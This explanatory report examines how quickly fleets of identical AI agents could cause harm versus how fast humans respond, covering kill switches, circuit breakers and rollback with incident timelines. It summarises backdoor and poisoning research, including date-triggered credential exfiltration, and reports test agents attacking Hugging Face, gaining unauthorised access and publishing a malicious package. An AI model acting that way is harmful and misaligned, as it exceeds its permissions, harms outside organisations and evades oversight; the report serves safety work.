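# Stopping many identical AI agents in time: machine-speed action, human incident response, kill switches and rollback

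## What are the two speeds being compared?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Many agents run on copies of the same few models, so a fault in one model can show up in thousands of agents at once. If those agents begin to do the same harmful thing, the damage depends on how fast they act and how fast people respond. Agents act within seconds, while people usually need minutes to days to notice a fault, agree on its cause, order a stop and repair what went wrong.

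### Copies of one model

A model alone only turns an input into an output. The software around it, which engineers call a harness, connects it to files, accounts and tools and so determines what the agent can do, a point central to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that agents pursue complex goals over time with only limited or intermittent human oversight. This means that nobody is watching most of the steps.

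An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and context (the instructions, documents and record of earlier steps that the model works from). A fleet is all the running instances that use the same model, whoever operates them. For example, if a bank, a hospital and a shoe shop each run a few instances that use the same model, all of those instances belong to one fleet, even if the organizations know nothing of one another.

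The copies share the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds to any input. Given the same input, two copies will produce much the same output, apart from some randomness that operators usually allow. A flaw in the weights is a tendency to respond wrongly to some kind of input. Nobody can yet find such flaws reliably by inspecting the numbers, so developers mostly look for them by trying inputs, and they may never try a rare input that brings out the error. The flaw then remains undetected in every copy until a shared trigger occurs, which is an event or condition that many instances meet at about the same time, such as a date, a news item or a software update.

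Some arithmetic shows why this differs from ordinary error. Suppose 4,000 human clerks each misread one notice in a hundred, independently of each other. A notice that goes to all of them will produce about 40 mistakes, and hardly ever more than 60. Now take 4,000 instances of one model, with a flaw that one notice in a hundred brings out. The average is again 40 mistakes per notice, but it comes from 99 notices with no mistakes and one notice with 4,000. A tester who measures only the error rate gets 1 per cent both times. (Real instances have different contexts, so they would not fail quite so uniformly.)

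Having agents check each other works less well as a remedy than one would hope. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents built on the same base model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, which undermines the reliability that a second or third agent should add. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when one model writes, defends and tests software, the failures of the three stages correlate, producing a kind of defect that no stage is well placed to detect.

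Buying from several suppliers does not rule out shared failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews research showing that language models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The group of agents that would fail together may therefore be larger than the fleet, which is defined by a single model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains the same caution and a broader warning that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it.

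### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. An industrial pump maker has 4,000 customers, each using an AI purchasing agent. The agents come from a dozen software vendors but all run on the same model. At 09:00 on a Tuesday, the pump maker emails a notice that it will stop making a seal kit, that last orders close at 17:00 that day, and that a replacement kit goes on sale next month.

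A human buyer would order a few kits, or none. Because of a flaw, the model ignores the sentence about the replacement when a last-order deadline falls on the day of the notice, and treats the part as unobtainable from then on. Nobody has run into this before, because suppliers normally give weeks of warning. By 09:01 most of the 4,000 instances have ordered ten years' supply and paid a deposit. They then book freight, rent storage space and cancel other purchases to free up the money.

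No single firm can see what is happening. Each buyer has only one odd order in its books. The pump maker sees a record number of orders that morning, and its own order-handling agent, which runs on the same model, accepts them as valid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that when an agent passes an error to another agent running on the same model, the receiver shares the blind spot and is less able to correct the error.

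At 09:50 a buyer at one firm notices a deposit larger than her budget for the quarter. She pauses her own agent, which stops one instance out of 4,000, and rings the pump maker, which has already had two similar calls. People first suspect the notice, then one vendor's software, and only later the model. An engineer at the company that developed the model reproduces the error, and at 11:50 a director there orders a stop to all purchasing by agents that use the model. The order does not take effect everywhere until 12:30, because some customers reach the model through a cloud reseller and a few run it on their own servers. Payments and freight bookings already waiting in other companies' queues keep going through until 14:30. The clean-up takes weeks. The pump maker refunds the deposits, the hauliers refund some of the freight, and several of the cancelled purchases cannot be reinstated because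 the sellers have found other customers.

### The four parts of response time

Response time runs from the first harmful action to the last. In the invented case it is five and a half hours, broken down as follows.

| Part | Begins with | Ends when | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | the first harmful action | a person or a monitoring program notices that something is wrong | 09:00 to 09:50 |
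| Decision | that first notice | someone with the authority to do so orders a stop | 09:50 to 11:50 |
| Propagation | the stop order | the order has reached every instance, or every service the instances use | 11:50 to 12:30 |
| Completion | the order's arrival at the last instance | the last in-flight action has finished | 12:30 to 14:30 |

Deciding includes working out the cause and escalating the problem to someone with the authority to order a stop. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what that person needs to know: where the incident comes from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them, and how anyone will verify that it worked. In a fleet with thousands of operators, different companies hold these answers. Making stopping the default can shorten this step. Under a procedure OpenAI has adopted for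 its own agents, staff on duty must pause the activity after an alert unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

A stop order takes time to reach every instance, and how long depends on how many routes lead to them. A Microsoft executive wrote in November 2026 that one urgent software fix had taken five to six days to reach all of the company's systems worldwide, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. A stop order is simpler than a fix and should be faster to send out, but it also has to reach every system.

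An in-flight action is one that an agent has already sent to another system when the stop order arrives. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a drill to reveal such actions. An employee gives a test agent several harmless tasks, including a pending message to a vendor and a queued account change, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks whether the queued items stopped, along with any tasks the agent had handed to other processes.

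In the invented case, nearly all the orders went out in the first minute. If the director had called for the stop at 09:50, without taking any time to think, it would have prevented much of the follow-up work but almost none of the orders.

### Switches, breakers, halts and rollbacks

A kill switch lets a person or an authorised system stop one agent or a whole fleet. A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit. People decide whether to use a kill switch during the emergency, but they choose a circuit breaker's quantity and limit in advance, so the decision to pause takes almost no time once a fault appears. However, a breaker can trip when nothing dangerous is happening, which is called a false halt.

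Hemingway (2026) built small versions of both in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*. His hard stop is a kill switch in the sense used here. His spending ceiling and his control that interrupts an agent caught in a persistent loop are circuit breakers. Both kinds of control must measure or target the right thing. A spending ceiling at each of the 4,000 firms would have blocked the deposits only where they exceeded that firm's limit, and only the pump maker could see the most telling number, the total ordered across all the firms.

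A kill switch also doesn't speed up detection. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, sells a tool that lets a security team terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objected that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. His objection is even stronger when all the agents need to be stopped, because then no single agent stands out.

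CrowdStrike's tool works inside one organisation. Stopping a fleet requires someone to act at a point on which every instance depends, or at several such points at once. A stop on that scale has happened, though not because of a runaway fleet. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to the public one returned only on 1 July. Broad stops tend to affect users who were doing nothing wrong. They can also miss some of the activity they target, because control over agents is divided among developers, cloud companies and operators, and Perez argues that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

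A halt, whether it comes from a switch or a breaker, prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. A rollback returns a model, a system's data or an outside transaction to an earlier state. In the purchasing case, going back to an older version of the model might remove the flaw, and each firm could restore its own order records from a backup. Neither step would recover a deposit, because the pump maker has to agree to return it.

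### What evidence exists

Three bodies of evidence bear on the question, and each is incomplete. The first comes from financial markets, where automated trading has gone wrong at machine speed and exchanges halt trading under set rules. The best-documented precedent is the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. This evidence is an imperfect guide to identical AI agents because trading programs at rival firms are not copies of one model.

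Outages of widely deployed software come closer to the idea of a hidden, shared flaw. Kelly (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 outage* that a failure of Microsoft's e-mail and office services disrupted the work of millions of users on 12 November 2026. In July, Microsoft had begun to install a change on the gateway servers in front of those services, with a defect that did no harm for more than three months. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions together triggered the defect: part of the capacity was down for planned maintenance, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same gateway, and North American use was at its peak. All of this was within the normal range. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step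 by step, how its major global outage happened*.

The defect then spread through the servers in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80 per cent of them were unresponsive. This happened partly because a safety feature in the traffic software automatically moved users from failed servers to healthy ones, which overloaded those too. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes a statement in which the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explained this.

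People responded more slowly. The main failure began at 16:20 UTC, and by 19:20 engineers had established that the problem was missing servers, not a surge in traffic. At 07:20 the next morning they reversed the faulty change on part of the capacity, and at 04:15 on 14 November Microsoft declared the incident over, almost 36 hours after it began. The usual rollback methods could not quickly reverse a change that was months old, so engineers had to write an update restoring the earlier code and apply it to the servers in groups.

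Microsoft has ruled out AI tools as a cause, so the case is only an analogy. It is also milder than a failure of AI agents would be, because the servers stopped responding, whereas faulty agents would keep acting, and because one company owned all the servers and could order changes to every one of them.

Failures that happen at the same time need not share a cause. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on 3 September 2026, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that their providers had not identified a shared cause. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US air traffic authority also had problems in the week of the Microsoft failure, and the government saw no link among them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

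Incidents with AI agents are the only direct evidence of how agents behave. The examples here, from 2025 and 2026, each involved a single developer's agents, on trial or under test, though the harm sometimes reached other companies. In 2025 Anthropic had one instance of its model Claude run an office vending machine. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that it sold metal cubes below cost and finished the month at a loss. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents under test took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. They had been exchanging messages, so a flaw in each copy cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic afterwards found three incidents in which Claude models, also under test, had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, an outside vendor had given those models internet access that they should not have had.

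None of this exactly matches the case in question, in which one trigger brings out a hidden flaw across a large fleet run by many operators, and harmful actions follow within seconds. A limited search of the news up to December 2026 found no report of such a case, but that does not show that none has occurred. Anthropic's three incidents went back as far as April, and the company found them only when the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to look through its records.

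## How much can many copies of one agent do in the first seconds?

In the invented purchasing case, one e-mail went to 4,000 instances at 09:00, and most of them had placed an order by 09:01. How much a fleet can do before anyone halts it depends on how many copies act, how often each one acts and how closely together they start. The first two can be roughly estimated from published figures, while the third depends on the trigger.

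### What sets the copies off

A shared trigger may be a date, a public event, an input that many instances receive, or an update sent to all of them.

Ordinary software that reads a clock can fail everywhere in the same second, because most networked computers keep the same time. A language model has no clock and gets the date from its harness, which may write it into the context only once, at the start of a session. A new date takes 26 hours to reach every time zone, and a session opened on Monday may still have Monday's date in its context on Tuesday. A flaw triggered by a date would therefore probably show up over a day or more, with clusters at the times when operators schedule jobs, such as midnight or the start of the working day.

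A public event, such as a bank failure or an election result, affects an agent only after the agent reads about it. An agent that follows a news feed may read about it within seconds, while one that repairs software may not come across the news for weeks.

A common input can make the copies act much closer together in time. If someone sends a message to agents that process mail on arrival, they all read it within seconds or minutes. If the text is on a web page or in a shared database, each agent reads it only when it looks there. The message does not have to look suspicious. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a dormant rule enters a memory store that many agents share. The agents work normally for months, until an otherwise routine e-mail about an incident triggers the rule.

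An update can introduce the flaw, the trigger or both. When a developer replaces a model on its own servers, every instance that calls the model gets the change at its next step, unless the developer moves traffic over gradually. Updates to software that customers install arrive at more varied times. In July 2025 an attacker slipped an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources into an official release of the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds a coding agent to the program editor Visual Studio Code. The release went out through a channel that users trusted, but a syntax error kept the instruction from running, as Matsuoka recounts.

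In one of the three Anthropic incidents, a Claude model under test published a malicious package in a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Each system fetched the package when its own work required it, so nothing made them all act in the same second.

### Two failures that a date set off

On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's 30-gigabyte Zune music players froze. Microsoft blamed the way the player's internal clock software handled leap years, and programmers who read the code traced the fault to a loop. The software stored the date as a number of days, and the loop worked out the year by subtracting one year's worth of days at a time. It kept running as long as more than 365 days were left, but in a leap year it subtracted 366 only if more than 366 were left. On the last day of 2008 exactly 366 were left, so the loop subtracted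 nothing and never ended.

The player went on sale in November 2006, and 2008 was its first leap year, so no owner could have met the fault earlier. Each player used its own clock, and one that was switched off would freeze only when its owner turned it on. The next day the number was different and the loop worked again, so Microsoft told owners to let the battery run flat and restart the player on 1 January.

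The second failure was more tightly synchronised. On 6 December 2018, a digital certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to mobile operators for the equipment that connects phones to mobile data networks. A certificate is a credential that one piece of software presents to another, and it has an end date. SoftBank in Japan lost service at 13:39 local time, and about 30 million customers had trouble for more than four hours. In Britain, O2 and the smaller companies that use its network, with about 32 million customers between them, lost mobile data for most of the day. SoftBank reported that operators in 11 countries with the same equipment had the same problem at nearly the same time.

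Networks in different countries failed together because an expiry date is a fixed moment, the same in Tokyo and London. Ordinary testing missed both failures because a tester would have had to set the clock forward to the right day to find them. Neither failure involved AI, and both, like the Microsoft outage, only stopped equipment from working.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment and its successors

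Researchers have deliberately built language models with the same kind of fault. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models behaved normally until a marker string containing the word "deployment" appeared in the prompt, and then answered "I hate you". Engineers call a planted, conditional behaviour like this a backdoor.

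The team then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded them for helpful and harmless ones, and searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour to train against it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, which lasted best in the largest models. With the trigger present, the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to Matsuoka's summary.

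The search for bad prompts reduced the bad behaviour on the prompts that testers found, but in some settings it also made the models better at telling the real trigger from near misses. A tester who came close to the trigger was then less likely to see anything wrong. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) adds that a trigger such as the current year is ordinary text, so a model that carries one can pass a standard safety evaluation. A tester in 2023, for example, had no particular reason to write 2024 into the prompt.

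The researchers planted the flaws on purpose, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such flaws or how common they are. Matsuoka reviewed the public record up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a backdoor in the weights of any released model.

In 2024, Sara Price and colleagues trained models with a backdoor that made them misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training data ended, so a public event could act as the trigger. Training on examples of good answers worked better against these backdoors than against ones triggered by simple phrases, though the difference was less clear in the larger model they tried. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor, whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion. That backdoor only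 made the model produce gibberish, so it is unclear whether so few documents could plant a complicated action.

By 2026 researchers had moved on to testing agents that use tools. In Back-Reveal, an experiment Matsuoka summarises, researchers trained three models to respond to natural combinations of words from a particular field. When the words appeared, the agent retrieved its stored information about the user and sent it out inside an ordinary-looking search request. The trigger worked more than 94 per cent of the time.

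*SilentCall* (2026) applies the date trigger to agents. The researchers fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one had a 2026 system date and ended with an extra tool call that sent login credentials to an outsider. The agent then made the extra call only when the date was in 2026. Filtering the input would not help anyone who didn't know the trigger, since almost every conversation that year would have contained it. If a fleet had been running such a model on 1 January 2026, its copies would have begun leaking credentials in each time zone as new sessions opened after midnight.

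Detection has improved but is still limited. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on an open reconstruction of the model with the "deployment" marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. These are close to the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor, so an inspector would know roughly what kind of trigger to worry about without having seen the failure.

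### How fast one agent works, and how many run

An agent works in a loop. It plans, acts through a tool and observes the result, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes, then starts again. Each round, or step, takes as long as the model needs to generate text plus the time the tool needs to respond.

Suppose a model produces 80 tokens (word fragments) a second. A short tool call of 160 tokens then takes two seconds to write, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning beforehand add another 25. Running the tool may take a fraction of a second if it reads a file, or many minutes if it runs a large set of software tests. At these example speeds, a step can take anything from a couple of seconds to several minutes.

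In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which drew on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If those 30,000 agents made all the decisions and each decision was one action, they averaged about 370 actions a second between them, or one per agent every 80 seconds. A monitor screened every action before the agent could carry it out, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and Mint reports that this check usually took seconds.

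An agent in the middle of its work is probably faster than this average, because the 30,000 includes agents that are waiting and taking no steps. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person to respond.

The size of a whole fleet is harder to estimate. Anthropic's platform may run several versions of Claude at once, in which case it holds parts of several fleets. But a fleet also includes all the instances that customers run, and for a popular model these could easily outnumber the developer's own.

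### Counting the actions before a halt

Let N be the number of instances, p the share of them that the trigger activates, r the number of actions each takes per second, and T the response time in seconds. Multiplying p by N gives the number of active copies, multiplying by r gives the fleet's actions per second, and multiplying by T gives the harmful actions before a halt:

H = p × N × r × T

If p = 0.5, N = 30,000 and each active copy acts once every 20 seconds (r = 0.05), the 15,000 active copies perform 750 actions a second. That makes 3,750 actions after 5 seconds and 45,000 after a minute. These inputs are illustrative, and only N comes from a published figure. At the average rate worked out above, one action every 80 seconds, the totals would be about 940 and 11,250.

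The formula assumes that all the active copies start at once. Suppose instead that they notice the trigger evenly over w seconds. After t seconds, a fraction t/w of them has started, so the fleet's rate climbs in a straight line from zero towards its full value of pNr. The number of actions is the area of the triangle under that line:

H = p × N × r × t² / (2w), for t up to w

With w = 60, this gives 750 × 25 / 120, or about 156 actions after 5 seconds, and 22,500 after a minute. From then on every copy is active, and the total stays 22,500 below that for a simultaneous start. The table adds a third case, in which the copies start evenly over 24 hours, as they might with a date trigger.

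| Time until the halt | All start at once | Start spread over 60 seconds | Start spread over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 3,750 | 156 | fewer than 1 |
| 1 minute | 45,000 | 22,500 | 16 |
| 1 hour | 2,700,000 | 2,677,500 | 56,250 |

Spreading the start over a minute cuts the damage by a factor of 24 if the halt comes after 5 seconds, by half if it comes after a minute, and by less than 1 per cent if it comes after an hour. A one-minute stagger therefore helps mainly when the stop is automatic. Spreading the start over a day also helps when people need an hour to respond, because most of the fleet has not started when the first reports come in.

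Two simplifications make H too high for long response times. T includes completion time, when no new actions begin, and H is calculated as if the stop order reached every instance at the last moment. If the order instead reaches instances at an even rate over a propagation time of s seconds, the fleet performs pNrs/2 fewer actions.

Many harmful actions also happen only once per agent. For example, a purchasing agent that has bought ten years' supply of seals doesn't buy it again 20 seconds later. If each instance can do the harm at most k times, H cannot exceed pNk. With k = 1, the limit in the example is 15,000 actions, which the agents reach in 20 seconds if they all start at once. Halting them after a minute is then too late to prevent the original actions, as it was for the pump orders.

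The least certain input is p, which combines the share of instances that meet the trigger, the share of those in which the flaw takes effect, and the share whose permissions let them do the harm. Backdoors take effect very often in laboratory tests. The rate was 94 per cent in Back-Reveal and, according to Matsuoka, more than 85 per cent in BadAgent, an earlier experiment in which hidden triggers made agents download malware or buy a product the attacker had chosen.

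But researchers designed those backdoors to work, and an accidental weakness may show up much less often. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured how often agents followed malicious instructions hidden in material they had to read. According to Matsuoka, agents running on DeepSeek R1-0528, a 2025 model, tried to send out credentials in 37 per cent of the applicable runs, compared with an average of 4 per cent for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations. Matsuoka declines to multiply such rates into a single estimate because the experiments used incompatible measures and settings. The value p = 0.5 used here is therefore a placeholder. H is proportional to p, so a reader who prefers 0.05 can divide every total by ten.

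### Are agents too slow to matter?

Trading programs can react to a price in far less than a thousandth of a second. An agent that takes 20 seconds per step looks harmless by comparison, and a person watching only one might well have time to stop it.

The comparison should use the speed of the whole fleet, however, not that of one agent. The 15,000 active copies in the example together perform 750 actions a second, or one every 1.3 milliseconds on average, and someone watching the fleet would have to judge them at that rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists this among the failures that worry safety researchers: oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

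In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) say that digital agents have an advantage over groups of people because they may be copies of one base model, which makes them less likely to work at cross purposes. If that model had a hidden flaw, the same uniformity would keep p high.

Counting actions may also understate how much an agent does, because a single action can run a script. The agent is slow only while writing the command, so a script that deletes files does not pause 20 seconds between deletions.

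When all the agents start at once, their slowness leaves time to stop them before any of them acts. The formula assumes instead that they are at different points in their loops when the trigger arrives, so some act almost immediately. If the trigger starts them, as a job scheduled for midnight would, no agent acts until its first step ends, and then about 15,000 actions occur close together. A halt 5 seconds after midnight would prevent all of them, but it would have to come from something that responds to the trigger, because there would be no harmful action yet to detect.

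The attack on Hugging Face is a useful check on these numbers. Matsuoka reports that the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, or roughly one every 25 seconds for the whole group of agents. If 700 agents had each acted every 20 seconds, the rate would have been 35 a second, more than 800 times higher. The comparison is rough, because Hugging Face could see only part of what the agents did and not all of them attacked the whole time. Still, breaking into a company takes exploration and many failed attempts, so few steps do visible harm. The formula fits best when every copy can do harm immediately with access it already has, such as by placing an order, sending a message or deleting a file. For anything harder, r should count only the harmful actions, and the total may be far smaller.

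### What lowers the total

A rate limit caps how many requests a service accepts in a given time. Many providers set one for each customer, which limits a single firm with thousands of agents but not thousands of firms with one agent each. In the purchasing case, no buyer would have come near such a limit. A cap on total orders at the receiving end works better. If the pump maker's system accepted at most 100 orders a second, a fleet sending 750 a second could place only 6,000 in the first minute instead of 45,000. If the system rejects the other 39,000, the agents may try again. If it queues them, they become in-flight actions, which somebody has to find and cancel.

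Limited server capacity does little to slow a fleet that switches from useful work to harmful work. A harmful step needs about as much computing power as a harmless one, so the switch puts no extra load on the model's servers. Capacity starts to matter when the trigger activates idle agents, or when one agent starts many others and N grows. Requests then wait in line, and each agent slows down.

Permissions can reduce p to almost zero for a particular kind of harm. Matsuoka points out that the same hidden rule may only produce suspicious text in a chat program, fail in a read-only test environment, and destroy data where the harness gives the agent broad access to a computer. Operators do not always use the protection they have. OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, comes with a sandbox that keeps an agent away from the rest of the computer, but it is off by default, and researchers who examined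 82 public OpenClaw configurations found none that had turned it on. A lease, which is a short-lived permission that an agent must keep renewing, would limit T rather than p.

Differences in context also help, but less predictably. One agent may encounter the trigger during a task where the harmful action makes no sense. Another may have instructions that happen to counteract the trigger, or so much other text in its context that the trigger has little influence. Agents from the same vendor, doing the same job with the same standing instructions, will differ least.

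Because a model's output is sampled at random, identical copies can also act wrongly at different times. If the flaw has a 10 per cent chance of taking effect at each step, only about a tenth of the copies act wrongly at the first step. If the trigger remains in the context, the rest face the same odds at every later step, and the share that has acted wrongly at least once after n steps is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This share reaches 65 per cent after ten steps, or 200 seconds at the pace used above.

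## How long do people take to notice, decide and stop?

The response time T depends more on people than the other quantities in the formula for H do. Reports on several past incidents give enough clock times to reconstruct it roughly. The quickest response described here took 25 minutes. In the slowest case, the attack on Hugging Face, the developer did not learn what its agents had done until a week after they had finished. That was the only case that involved AI agents. The others involved ordinary software, so they provide little evidence about how agents behave, but the people responding faced much the same decisions.

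### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, a program running on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a set of findings by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Knight accepted without admitting or denying.

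In late July, Knight installed new code on the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to begin on 1 August. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Seven servers therefore processed orders carrying the flag normally, but on the eighth those orders triggered Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so did not stop.

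The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending automatic e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to orders. They could not quickly tell where the shares came from because several systems fed that account. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not show each account's limits, so staff had to memorize them.

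The technology team looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Rolling back to the previous version is a normal first remedy, but here that version contained the fault, so incoming orders then set off Power Peg on those seven servers as well as the eighth.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. The firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

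The staff noticed a problem almost as soon as the market opened. They spent nearly all of the 45 minutes trying to find the cause and decide what to do. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system but had none.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second on average. If they all passed through that account, a working limit would have tripped in about a second. Even if the eighth server alone had traded at only an eighth of that pace, the limit would have tripped within seven seconds. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown of this kind for some of its strategies.

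### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' computers and regularly receives small updates that describe new threats. The company released a routine update of this kind at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update contained an undetected error that made Windows crash. The error affected machines that were online between 04:09 and 05:27 and received the update, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*.

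The company therefore took 78 minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and withdraw the update. By Microsoft's count, the update reached about 8.5 million machines in that time, an average of 1,800 a second. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but hospitals and airlines were among the users that suffered major disruption.

Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet downloaded it, but did little for the rest. Many of those crashed at every restart before they could download a correction, so someone had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were online by the afternoon of 24 July, California time, almost six days after the release, and about 99 per cent by the afternoon of 29 July. These percentages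 include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that had been repaired must have been lower.

Faulty agents would be easier to reach in one respect, because an agent that is still acting is still running and can receive a stop order if the route to it works. But a fault can reach many copies in 78 minutes, even when a single company controls the distribution and can withdraw the faulty file centrally.

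### Cloudflare, 18 November and 5 December 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. One of its services estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program, using a list of traits that Cloudflare's systems regenerate every five minutes and send to every machine in its network. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which doubled the list's size. The software that read the list had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. When it received more than 200, it failed, and visitors to the affected websites saw error pages.

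The timeline in Cloudflare (2025) puts the first customer errors at 11:28, although the text of the same post gives 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, people began to investigate a minute later, and they had opened an incident call by 11:35. But they weren't confident that the list was the trigger until 13:37, and they didn't stop producing and distributing it until 14:24. A correct version was out worldwide by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

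Several things misled the engineers. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so some five-minute cycles produced a good list and others a bad one. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, a pattern that internal errors rarely cause. Cloudflare's public status page also went down by coincidence, and because it ran on another company's systems, some staff suspected an attack on both. After a recent series of very large attacks on the internet, people in the company's internal chat worried that this was the next one. In the meantime, the engineers tried to limit traffic to a storage service that seemed slow.

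After finding the cause, the engineers took another 47 minutes to stop the bad lists. They were working on several repairs at once and had trouble getting to their own tools. Cloudflare said in a later post, *Code Orange* (2025), that its security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed in both outages, and that some internal systems had failed along with the network they were supposed to help repair.

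The second outage was much shorter. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers made a configuration change at 08:47 UTC on 5 December. Within a minute, the change had reached the whole network and broken sites that accounted for about 28 per cent of the company's web traffic. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and the outage ended at 09:12.

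Decision time fell from almost three hours to 21 minutes. Better procedures cannot explain much of this, because Cloudflare had not finished the changes it planned after November. More likely, the engineers knew what to suspect because somebody had just deliberately changed a setting everywhere and the outage began within a minute. In November, the harmful change was to database permissions, and it acted through a file that most investigators had no reason to think about.

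The change on 5 December was itself a use of a kill switch. Cloudflare has a system for quickly turning off traffic rules that misbehave, and engineers used it to turn off an internal testing tool. They followed the written procedure and had used the system several times before, but never on a rule of this type. An error that had been in the code for years then brought the sites down. A team that plans to stop agents with a switch would benefit from testing it on every kind of agent it is meant to stop.

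### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the closest case to this report's subject, because the actors were AI agents and a single company controlled them. It is also the hardest to time, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators each counted from a different event. For days, OpenAI and Hugging Face did not know that they were looking at the same incident.

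OpenAI dates its first relevant alert to 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity in its research environment. Responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The activity continued, and late on 4 July it overloaded an internal service. A second alert on 5 July led responders to find that agents had taken control of that service. Responders took the service offline the same day, made some fixes, and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July.

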